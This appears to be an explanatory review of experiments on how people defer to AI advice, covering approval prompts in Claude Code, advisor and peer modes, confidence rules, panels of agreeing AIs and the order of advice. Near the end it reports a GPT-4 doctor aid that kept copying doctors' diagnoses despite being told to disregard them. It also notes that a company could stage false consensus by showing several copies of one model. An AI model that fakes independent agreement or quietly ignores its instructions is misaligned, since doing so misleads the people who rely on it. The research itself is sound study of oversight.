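People who keep control often have to decide repeatedly whether to accept what an AI proposes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* studied 7,200 such decisions by 240 people. They checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, and each time they could accept a simulated AI's output or rely on themselves. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks.

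People's choices depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was. They updated these beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. For example, if someone thought the AI was right 80% of the time and then saw enough errors to justify lowering this to 60%, they would lower it only to about 70% and keep accepting answers they should now doubt.

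People also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If one person's estimate was 20 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was still 6 to 8 points higher at the start of the next. Those beliefs may not suit the new task, since an AI that corrects grammar well may plan trips badly. People who make each decision themselves can therefore keep repeating a mistake, because every decision depends on the same outdated belief.

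According to the paper's introduction, self-confidence did not predict delegation after controlling for beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The paper is therefore weaker evidence than its abstract suggests for the claim that confident people defer less.

### How users give up the final say

Many people who use AI agents at work give up control they could have kept. The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it has to ask the user before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

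That figure alone is weak evidence of deference, since most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too. To find out whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, so over-reliance per wrong AI answer, the measure used earlier, was 86.4%.

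Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. People probably stop reading after so many harmless requests, though some of the testers who got that far may also have been clicking through quickly from the start.

Anthropic published these figures about its own product to explain why an automated check would replace most of the requests. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Real developers might be more careful with their own files, but they see many more requests over a working week.

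The same users can be much more critical of plans. They reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents before it starts work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the user will get. Rejecting a plan may also only mean that the user wants something changed. Users have the final say over both commands and plans, but they seem to use it mainly on plans.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either turned off an AI agent's permission requests or told it not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

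New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study. By the do-nothing test, the more experienced users are moving the agent from advisor to decision-maker, because it no longer waits for their approval.

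This could reflect growing trust or growing familiarity with the settings. Manual approval was the default, so some people may have wanted more automation from the start and only later learned how to turn it on. Anthropic itself makes this point in the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they haven't necessarily stopped paying attention. Instead of approving every step, they may now intervene occasionally, when something looks wrong. This could be a better use of their attention, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they step in at the right moments.

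These habits differ from what Park and colleagues found when they asked people about letting an AI act for them, which people often said they would refuse. The two groups aren't comparable, since developers who use a coding agent have already decided to let an AI act, and testing code is less personal than apologising to a friend. But the contrast suggests that reluctance in hypothetical cases may not predict what people do once an agent is working for them and keeps asking for permission.

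### When somebody else has the final say

A person can also defer more to an AI because someone else controls it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this at a large German savings bank. Customers decided whether to invest €100 of the researchers' money in each of ten personal loans. At least one in ten participants received the result of one of their decisions. Each customer decided once before receiving advice and once afterwards.

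Customers in all three groups had the final say over their own investments, but the source of the advice varied. One group received it from an AI that predicted whether borrowers would default. A second received advice from a banker who had seen the AI's risk ratings and then made the final recommendation. A third received the same advice as the second, but the researchers said it came from a banker and didn't mention the AI.

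Among the 130 customers analysed, final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with an AI than from the AI alone. The two sources gave different advice on some loans, which complicates the comparison. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% when one wasn't.

The researchers found no significant difference between how often customers followed a banker working with an AI and how often they followed a banker who seemed to be working alone. Customers should have followed the pair more if they expected the banker and the AI to catch each other's mistakes. An online experiment with 100 people pointed to emotional trust instead. Participants felt more comfortable with advice when a banker was involved, and this was linked to following it more.

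Giving a banker the final say did not detectably improve the advice. In an earlier stage, 27 bankers had each judged ten loans before and after seeing the AI's risk ratings. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, so they weren't just passing on its advice. They were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.23). By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with the bankers being anywhere from about 8 points less accurate than the AI to 2 points more accurate.

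Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with a banker and an AI earned about 45% more than those with an AI alone. They benefited because most of the advice was good, with both sources right on seven of the ten loans. The researchers warn that with an unreliable AI, the same reassurance could lead people to follow bad advice. A bank could therefore make its customers less sceptical by adding a human reviewer who corrects nothing.

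### Does control protect people from wrong advice?

People like having control, and it is natural to assume that control protects them. Lawmakers partly rely on this assumption. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the vast majority of participants also thought a person should almost always monitor an algorithm's decisions.

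For a veto to improve accuracy, people have to overrule the AI's wrong answers much more readily than its right ones. In a yes-or-no task, where overruling a wrong answer always produces a right one, the accuracy of the final decisions is:

accuracy with a veto = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × h

Here p is the AI's accuracy, h is the share of its wrong answers that the person overrules, and f is the share of its right answers that the person overrules. The veto improves on the AI alone only if:

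h ÷ f > p ÷ (1 − p)

The more accurate an AI is, the better a person has to be at telling its wrong answers from its right ones for overruling it to improve accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person has to be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, they have to be more than 19 times as likely.

The two invented interfaces from earlier, whose AI is right 80% of the time, fall on opposite sides of this line. With interface A, people overrule 20% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of two. Their final answers are right 76 times out of 100, so they would do better without a veto. With interface B, people overrule 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, a ratio of six, and their final answers are right 82 times out of 100. Both groups have the same control, so the difference comes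 from how well they choose which answers to overrule.

In the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people were less likely to change a recommendation when it was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong, and when they did change a badly wrong one, they tended to change it less. This happened whether the recommendation came from the model or from other people.

A likely reason is that participants saw the same facts the model used. Suppose a student has ambitious plans, wealthy parents and a liking for maths, but does poorly on the test. The model predicts a high score, but a person looking at the profile also expects one and sees nothing to correct. The model's worst errors occur on the most misleading profiles, which mislead people too. Participants also received no feedback during the task, so they couldn't learn where the model tended to fail.

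An AI's errors can influence people even when they make the judgement themselves. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants accused of various crimes with the support of a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements.

In the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people adjust the model made their predictions more accurate. This was because they were more likely to use the model, which was better at the task than they were, and not because they caught its mistakes. If the model had been worse than they were, the same offer of a small adjustment could have made their predictions less accurate by encouraging them to use it.

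Having the final say is more likely to protect people when they know something that the AI doesn't. A teacher who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test can correct a prediction that no one else would question. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which forecasters with such information sometimes made predictions more accurate by adjusting them substantially, and they caution that tight limits on adjustment may not help in those cases.

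The other is when the AI's mistakes do far more harm than needless refusals. The formula above counts all errors equally, but allowing a command that deletes a company's database does much more harm than blocking a harmless command and having to allow it later. If refusing a harmless command wastes a minute and running a dangerous one destroys weeks of work, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous commands may be worth having, provided that nothing better is available and nobody takes the approval as proof that the command is safe.

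## Whether people yield more to an AI presented as an equal or an authority

An AI can be a person's peer under a formal rule that gives their answers equal standing, as in Li and colleagues' peer mode. The AI's answer can then be chosen even though nobody has yielded to it. An AI can also be presented as a peer through a label or manner, such as the word "teammate", a human name or a friendly tone. This leaves the person's powers unchanged, so it affects the outcome only if it changes what people do.

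### How the more confident answer wins

The rule that gives each decision to the more confident party comes from research on pairs of people. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested it on pairs who never interacted. In the first study, 38 people decided which of two visual displays contained an odd one out and rated their confidence. Koriat paired people of similar accuracy, put their ratings on a common scale and took the more confident answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the better member of each pair. The rule beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs, and adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.88%.

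Choosing the more confident answer works when people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. But Koriat found that people are surest of the popular answer, whether or not it is right. When two people disagree about whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra, the surer one is more likely to be wrong. On visual questions that most participants got wrong, the more confident answers were right 19.87% of the time, compared with 26.60% for the better member of each pair and 31.89% for the less confident answers.

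The partners also need to be about equally good at the task. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, applied the rule to 29 pairs without matching them on ability. The rule outperformed the stronger partner only if the weaker partner's sensitivity (ability to detect small visual differences) was more than about 60% of the stronger partner's. Otherwise, the pair would have done better to follow the stronger partner every time.

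Pairs who were free to weigh each other's confidence did better than the rule when the partners' abilities differed. They tended to side with the partner whose confidence better predicted accuracy, which a rule that only compares two numbers can't do.

Bang and colleagues also tested putting both partners' ratings on a common scale first. This helped pairs of similar ability but slightly hurt unequal pairs, probably because the stronger partner had been right to be more confident. Confidence alignment has a similar effect, since it removes a difference in average confidence that may reflect a real difference in skill. Pescetelli and Yeung's argument that alignment is useful therefore applies best to partners of equal ability, and the participants in the income experiment were not equal to the AI in ability.

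### What alignment can cost in peer mode

Suppose a person is right on 64% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 80%, about the same as in the income experiment, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 0.64 × 0.80 = 51.2 | 0.36 × 0.80 = 28.8 |
| **AI wrong** | 0.64 × 0.20 = 12.8 | 0.36 × 0.20 = 7.2 |

They disagree on 28.8 + 12.8 = 41.6 questions, and the rule matters only for these. The AI is right on 28.8 of them, or 69%, so the rule has to pick the right side more than 69% of the time to beat the AI alone. Always taking the AI's answer gives 51.2 + 28.8 = 80 correct answers, while always picking the right side would give 92.8.

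If both parties' average confidence matches their accuracy, the AI is usually the more confident one and wins most disagreements. Now suppose the person's average confidence rises to 80% after working with the AI, and that neither party's confidence shows who is right in a particular disagreement. Choosing the more confident answer is then a coin toss, which gives:

51.2 + ½ × 41.6 = 72 correct answers

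The team now gets eight fewer answers right, although neither the person nor the AI has become worse at the task. If the team adopts the AI's answer in a share *w* of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, it gets 64 + 16*w* answers right. If an overconfident person won every disagreement, the team would get 64 right.

The coin toss is a pessimistic assumption. In Friedemann and colleagues' experiments, people's average confidence differed between the two partners, but their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well with either. If that also holds with an AI, confidence would still give some indication of who is right, and the loss would be smaller.

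It is also unrealistic to assume that people and the AI make independent errors, because a misleading profile can fool both. In the advisor group of the income experiment, they disagreed on at most 31% of decisions, compared with the 41.6% expected if their errors were independent. Settling disagreements by coin toss would still give about 72 correct answers out of 100, halfway between the two accuracies. But the AI was right in at least 76% of the disagreements, so a rule for settling them would have to be right more often than the AI was to improve on the AI alone.

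The same rise in confidence does less direct damage in advisor mode, where the user can remember that the AI is usually right and accept its answer. In peer mode, a few extra points of confidence can overturn a correct answer from the AI, even if the person was willing to accept it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that poor calibration was more strongly linked to low accuracy in their peer groups.

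The formal rule may still be a good idea in general. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent human and AI answers makes decisions more accurate. But the answers from Li and colleagues' participants may not have been fully independent. Participants answered each profile before seeing the AI's answer to it, but their confidence had already shifted on earlier profiles.

### Does it matter what people call the AI?

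To test the effect of the label alone, researchers would give everyone the same AI answers, describe the AI as a tool to one group, a teammate to another and an expert to a third, and count how often each group switched to the AI's answer. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that did this. The closest studies changed either who supposedly gave the advice or the AI's manner.

An older experiment shows how a label can matter. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave 436 US adults advice on one of four tasks. They told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from people, and described both sources as 80% accurate. Both groups got the same advice, the average answer of about 50 people who had done the task earlier, which the researchers sometimes shifted at random.

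| Task | Answers changed after "AI" advice | Answers changed after "human" advice | Who participants thought would do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting to an art period | 52.3% | 46.0% | AI |
| Recognising a city | 54.5% | 48.2% | AI |
| Predicting income | 47.5% | 41.8% | AI |
| Detecting sarcasm | 34.0% | 39.8% | People |

The AI label made people about 6 percentage points more likely to change their answers on three tasks and about 6 points less likely on the sarcasm task. When people did change an answer, the label had no detectable effect on how far they moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people use advice when they believe its source is good at the task.

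The figures count any noticeable change, including when the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so they don't measure how often people switched to advice they had first disagreed with. The link with beliefs is also uncertain, because participants stated their beliefs after the tasks and the link was not consistent in further groups told that the advice was 65% or 95% accurate.

Experts may be less influenced by the source of advice. When 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion, they changed 29.7% of their answers after advice labelled as coming from an AI and 29.8% after the same kind of advice labelled as coming from a human. With so few dermatologists, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

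This experiment compared an AI with human peers, so it doesn't show how people respond when designers call an AI a peer. But if labels work by changing people's view of the AI's competence, calling it an "expert" should increase deference more than calling it a "teammate", and either label should matter less once people have seen how often the AI is right.

### Human-like, warm and assertive AIs

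Designers can also make an AI seem like a colleague by giving it a human face and name. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this as part of a larger experiment with 348 people in Japan. Participants made 50 yes-or-no predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They answered, read advice from one or more AIs, and answered again.

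In one comparison, some participants got advice from three plainly presented AIs, and others from three AIs with photos, names and a conversational style. Their switch fractions were very similar:

| Task | Plain AIs | Human-like AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% |

None of the differences was significant. But each group had only about 30 people, and a rough calculation suggests that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Tsuchiya and Baba also recruited the human-like group separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

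The human-like presentation did change some of participants' opinions. On the income task, people felt more strongly that they had made the decisions on their own initiative (3.87 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.14). On the dating task, they rated the AIs higher on saving them effort (4.19, compared with 3.30). A study that measured only attitudes would have found that the presentation mattered but shown little about deference.

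A warm manner may not increase deference much either. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an AI's warmth and how far it adapted its arguments to the user's context. Participants judged a budget that an expert had recommended, and after talking to the AI, between 38% and 44% in every condition switched from approving it to rejecting it. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision after controlling for participants' initial views. This fits the idea that people defer to an AI more because they think it is capable than because it is friendly.

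The evidence on assertive wording is mixed. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of research on people working with AI agents, describes one study that found assertive wording increased reliance but not trust, and another that found no direct effect on reliance.

How designers introduce an AI can still change behaviour. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied on a writing assistant 20.1% less on average if they had first seen a description of its values, although the results only partly confirmed the researchers' hypothesis. A description of values, unlike the word "teammate", gives people a specific reason to think the AI's text might not express their own views.

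### When several AIs agree

Peer pressure usually comes from a group. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people went along with a unanimous group's obviously wrong answers in 37% of trials. Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether several AIs could have a similar effect by randomly assigning 260 of their participants to panels of one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple statistical model, that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, and a language model put the tree's reasoning into words.

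Three AIs helped people more than one did on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and the median rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The differences on the reoffending task were not significant. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The number of AIs did not significantly affect the switch fraction either, but whether they agreed with each other had a large effect. The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

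| Task | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, split 2–1 | Five AIs, unanimous | Five AIs, split 4–1 | Five AIs, split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

With five AIs, a single dissenter significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task.

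People also followed unanimous panels that were wrong. On the income task with three AIs, participants whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time when all three contradicted them and 60% of the time when two did. The same pattern appeared on the other two tasks.

People also became more confident when the AIs agreed. On the income task, average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6 after unanimous advice from three AIs, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice. People gave the second rating after reading the advice, so the change doesn't show whether a panel would also affect their confidence on the next case.

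Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random, so its effect is hard to isolate. The AIs tended to agree on easier cases. People were also more confident at first about the income profiles on which the AIs were unanimous, which suggests that these were easier for people too. A unanimous panel was also more likely to be right, so following it was often sensible. A stricter test would show different people the same case and randomly vary how many AIs agreed.

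People may follow a unanimous panel because they take its agreement as evidence, or because they feel uncomfortable standing alone. Tsuchiya and Baba think both played a part, and participants mentioned both in their comments. The ratings fit the first explanation better. On average, people who saw several plain AIs rated the pressure they felt between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, and in only one of the six groups did people who felt more pressure tend to switch more.

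The researchers argue that people weren't simply counting votes, because accuracy would then have kept rising with the size of the panel. But all of the decision trees learned from the same 500 cases, so a fourth and fifth tree may have added little to the first three, and accuracy could have levelled off even if people were counting votes.

For the same reason, agreement between AIs can mislead people who treat it like agreement between independent experts. A company could show users five copies of one model agreeing and give the impression of a consensus. The AI would still be acting as an advisor, so designers can increase deference considerably without changing its role.

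### Obeying a rule set by an AI

An authority can also tell people what to do without trying to convince them. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would obey an arbitrary rule from an AI as readily as one from a person, even when obeying cost them money.

In December 2025, 977 US adults saw 20 coins, each worth $0.10, in an online task. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and the participant could earn whatever was left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so obeying cost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. The researchers told about half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others that another user of the recruitment platform had.

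People obeyed the rule at almost the same rate whether it came from ChatGPT or a human (64.27% vs. 63.88%, p = 0.951). Suri and colleagues had predicted that people would obey the human more. They also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction. The income experiment had no such test for its comparison of modes.

People obeyed a rule from ChatGPT as often as one from other users, even though they felt less close to ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their closeness to ChatGPT at 3.9 on average and to other users at 5.7. How close someone felt to the source of the rule did not significantly predict whether they obeyed it in the task. It did predict their answers to later questions about whether they would obey if a given share of other people obeyed or disapproved of breaking the rule. For each extra point of closeness,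 people were about 2 percentage points more likely to say they would obey.

Suri and colleagues conclude that, at least in abstract tasks with little at stake, people follow rules regardless of who set them. About a third said they would follow the rule regardless of what others did or thought, and most of the rest took other people's behaviour or disapproval into account. The researchers caution that the source may matter more when a rule has moral consequences or when obeying it benefits whoever set it.

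Despite the paper's title, neither source had much authority. ChatGPT had no official power over the participants, and the other user was their equal. University researchers ran the experiment, so some participants may have been obeying them instead. The experiment therefore shows that a rule from an AI can influence people as much as one from a human peer, but not whether people would obey an AI supervisor more than an AI teammate.

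**Obeying a rule is also different from accepting a judgement.** People could wait for the plus sign without believing that waiting was a good idea, and most probably knew it was costing them money. There was no correct answer that ChatGPT might have known better than they did. Someone who adopts an AI's income prediction usually thinks it is more likely to be right than their own, so they let it replace their judgement.

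Two loan officers may defer to an AI credit score in the same way for different reasons. One may follow it because she thinks it predicts defaults better than she can, and the other because the bank requires him to. If the score starts making obvious mistakes, the first officer has a reason to stop following it, but the second may notice them and carry on. Showing him the AI's confidence or error rate would do little to change his decisions unless the bank also changed its rule.

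## How the order and content of advice change deference

An AI advisor can recommend an answer, present evidence and let the person draw the conclusion, or argue against the person's existing view. It can also give its advice before or after the person has formed a view. These all count as advisor mode because the person makes the final decision. Yet experiments that vary only the advice have found sizeable differences in how often people's final answers match the AI's. Most designs that help people resist wrong advice also seem to make them use less of the good advice.

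### Recommending, analysing and arguing back

Ma and colleagues ran an early, exploratory test of three styles of advice. In their experiment, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They answered each item alone, received help from an AI, and answered again. The help took one of three forms:

- A recommender named the most likely category and highlighted words for and against it.
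- An analyser highlighted words for and against every category and marked two of the three as likely, without saying which it ranked first.
- A devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the person's first answer, and suggested an alternative. It did this even when the AI's own prediction matched the person's.

The researchers gave each participant an AI that was right on either 90% or 65% of the items, and told them which. People got about 80% right on their own, so one AI was better than they were and the other was worse.

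The recommender led to the highest switch fraction with both AIs. With the weaker AI, people over-relied less on the analyser (p < 0.001) and the devil's advocate (p < 0.05) than on the recommender, but the devil's advocate also made them reject more correct answers. With the stronger AI, people made the most accurate decisions with the recommender. Participants were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, however accurate the AI was.

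These results are tentative because each combination of style and accuracy had only a little over 20 people. The stronger AI was also wrong on just two of the 20 items, so each person's over-reliance score with that AI depends on two answers.

The lower switch fractions are also partly a product of the design, because people can deliberately follow a prediction only if they know what it is. The analyser's users saw two likely categories and had to guess which one the AI ranked first. The devil's advocate objected to every answer, so its objections didn't show whether the AI agreed with the person. People may therefore have switched less because they couldn't tell what the AI predicted, rather than because they had become more sceptical of it.

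### Evidence for every option

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports a larger test in which 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, but the groups differed in what else they saw. The AI was wrong about six of the houses.

| What the AI showed | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
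|---|---|---|
| Its prediction and the evidence for it | 82% | 74% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence for and against all three price ranges | 76% | 53% |

The last column may include some people who chose a different wrong price range, because the paper's formula counts every wrong answer.

People who saw the prediction followed it only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. For people who saw evidence on all three price ranges, the difference was 22 points, so they were better at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. They took no longer to do the task.

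An AI that is wrong half the time makes recommendations look especially harmful. Suppose the percentages in the table stayed the same for an AI with accuracy *p*, and that the last column counts all wrong answers. The share of correct decisions would then be:

with a prediction = 0.822*p* + 0.261(1 − *p*)

with evidence on every option = 0.756*p* + 0.467(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.76, and above that people would do better if they saw the AI's prediction. This is only an illustration, since people would probably follow a better AI more readily once they noticed its accuracy. But it fits the news experiment, where the recommender did best with the AI that was right 90% of the time and lost its advantage with the one that was right 65% of the time.

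Everyone in the house-price experiment saw the AI's help before answering, and no group worked without it. So when the prediction was hidden, people who agreed with it were not necessarily deferring to it. A separate group of 95 people explained their choices in writing, which gives some idea of what they used. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored the evidence and judged the house by its features. Those who saw evidence on every option used it most.

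Recommendations can also change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how many. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, some received recommendations based on GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the AI's evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present.

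The researchers measured this with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two situations apart from their willingness to say "yes". The second quantity is the criterion, *c*:

*c* = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

A hit is a "yes" when the theme is present, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it isn't. Z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower *c* means a person says "yes" on weaker evidence. In the three groups that received recommendations, *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than among people who had no AI. In the group that saw evidence alone, *c* was not significantly different from that of people who had no AI.

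If *c* starts at 1.16, the baseline in the researchers' statistical model, and ability, which is Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), stays at 1.5, a fall of 0.34 in *c* would raise the hit rate from 34% to 47% and double the false-alarm rate from 3% to 6%. In police work, the extra false alarms could mean accusing more innocent people.

Benk and Miller see this as a hidden bias in how people weigh evidence, but it could also be plain deference. If the AI recommended "present" more often than people chose it on their own, anyone who followed its recommendations would choose "present" more often too. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation didn't show this shift, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

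### When a language model leaves out its answer

A language model can argue for an answer without stating it, leaving people to work out what it recommends. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people and advice from GPT-4o. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question, read the advice and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong about half the time.

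The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions after first disagreeing with it.

| Form of the advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% |
| The same, with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| The same, with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Argument that never states the answer | 58% | 37% |

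When the advice left out the answer, people resisted wrong advice more often (p = 0.002). They also used good advice less often, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.2). Unlike the house-price experiment, this one recorded people's first answers, and the argument pointed to one particular option. The fall in switching is therefore better evidence of a change in deference than the house-price result.

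The drawback was clearer with the jars, where people had to do the last step of the AI's calculation themselves. The share who moved at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and toward unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. People also spent much longer on the advice. Some may have decided working out the AI's number was too much trouble.

The simple reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice (p = 0.04), and only on the logic questions. This was one of many comparisons and rests on two questions, so it could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer.

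*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested the effect of adding analyses written by a language model to an AI's recommendation. The analyses had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance, whether people saw them one at a time or all at once.

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the few studies of reliance on language models focus on limited scenarios in which people judge factual statements as true or false. Participants in the logic experiment also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which an ordinary chatbot allows. A user who asks why an option is wrong may catch the AI's mistake or may get a second persuasive argument for that mistake.

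### Who answers first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one considers. Suppose someone would guess that a jar holds 500 beans, and an AI estimates 800. If they see the AI's number first, they might settle on 700. If they write down their own guess first, it becomes the anchor, and they might move only to 580.

Asking people to answer before seeing the AI's advice can therefore reduce deference in two ways. They look at the case without the AI's influence, which helps when the AI is wrong. They may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, even when the AI is right.

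*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two orders of advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight made their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's results.

| | AI first | Radiologist first |
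|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy of final diagnoses | 91% | 90% |
| X-rays on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The flagged findings are more informative about the effect of order than the first row. Most findings were absent from most X-rays, and the radiologists and the AI usually agreed about that, so the first row understates the effect.

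The AI displayed a red triangle next to any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who gave an initial answer before seeing the AI, the figures were 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so the triangle probably caused much of the jump, and it had more influence on radiologists who saw it from the start.

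The order made more difference for findings that were not critical. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 76% of flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that people put more effort into critical findings.

Radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's results changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with those results, although the AI alone was right 94% of the time. This protected them from some of its mistakes. On findings where experts were expected to agree, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other radiologists. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse than the others (94% compared with 96%).

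All of these results are uncertain because there were so few radiologists. Fogliato and colleagues treated results as significant at p < 0.1 rather than the usual 0.05, and the difference in flagged findings had a p-value of 0.07. The original analysis of Fogliato's earlier experiment on predicting rearrests, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, detected no anchoring.

A trial with a language model also found little difference in accuracy between doctors who saw the AI's assessment first and doctors who gave their own first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. The journal version analyses 70 doctors, 27 in the AI-first group and 43 in the doctor-first group.

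The doctors scored 85% on average when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it second. The 3-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Doctors who answered first had scored 75% before they consulted the AI, and the AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9% higher than those who consulted it second (p = 0.026).

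The trial can't show how much doctors deferred to the AI when they saw it first, because nobody knows what they would have answered without it. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so they revised their answers in at least two-fifths of the cases.

The doctors revised far more than the radiologists did, even though both groups answered first and had the final say. The figures aren't directly comparable, because each of the doctors' cases involved several answers and the radiologists' 5% refers to single findings. The advice was also very different, since the doctors received written criticism of their own reasoning and could discuss it with the AI, while the radiologists saw a percentage and a red triangle.

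**Doctors' answers can also anchor the AI.** Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a later comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had answered first, and in 3% of the others. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's answers, but concluded that the answers still sometimes influenced it.

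A doctor may then treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation of a diagnosis that the AI has partly copied. The two would agree more often even if the doctor never deferred to the AI. The X-ray system didn't have this problem, because it produced its results from the image alone. To get an independent second opinion from a chatbot, a doctor would have to ask for its assessment before revealing their own, even if they had already written theirs down.

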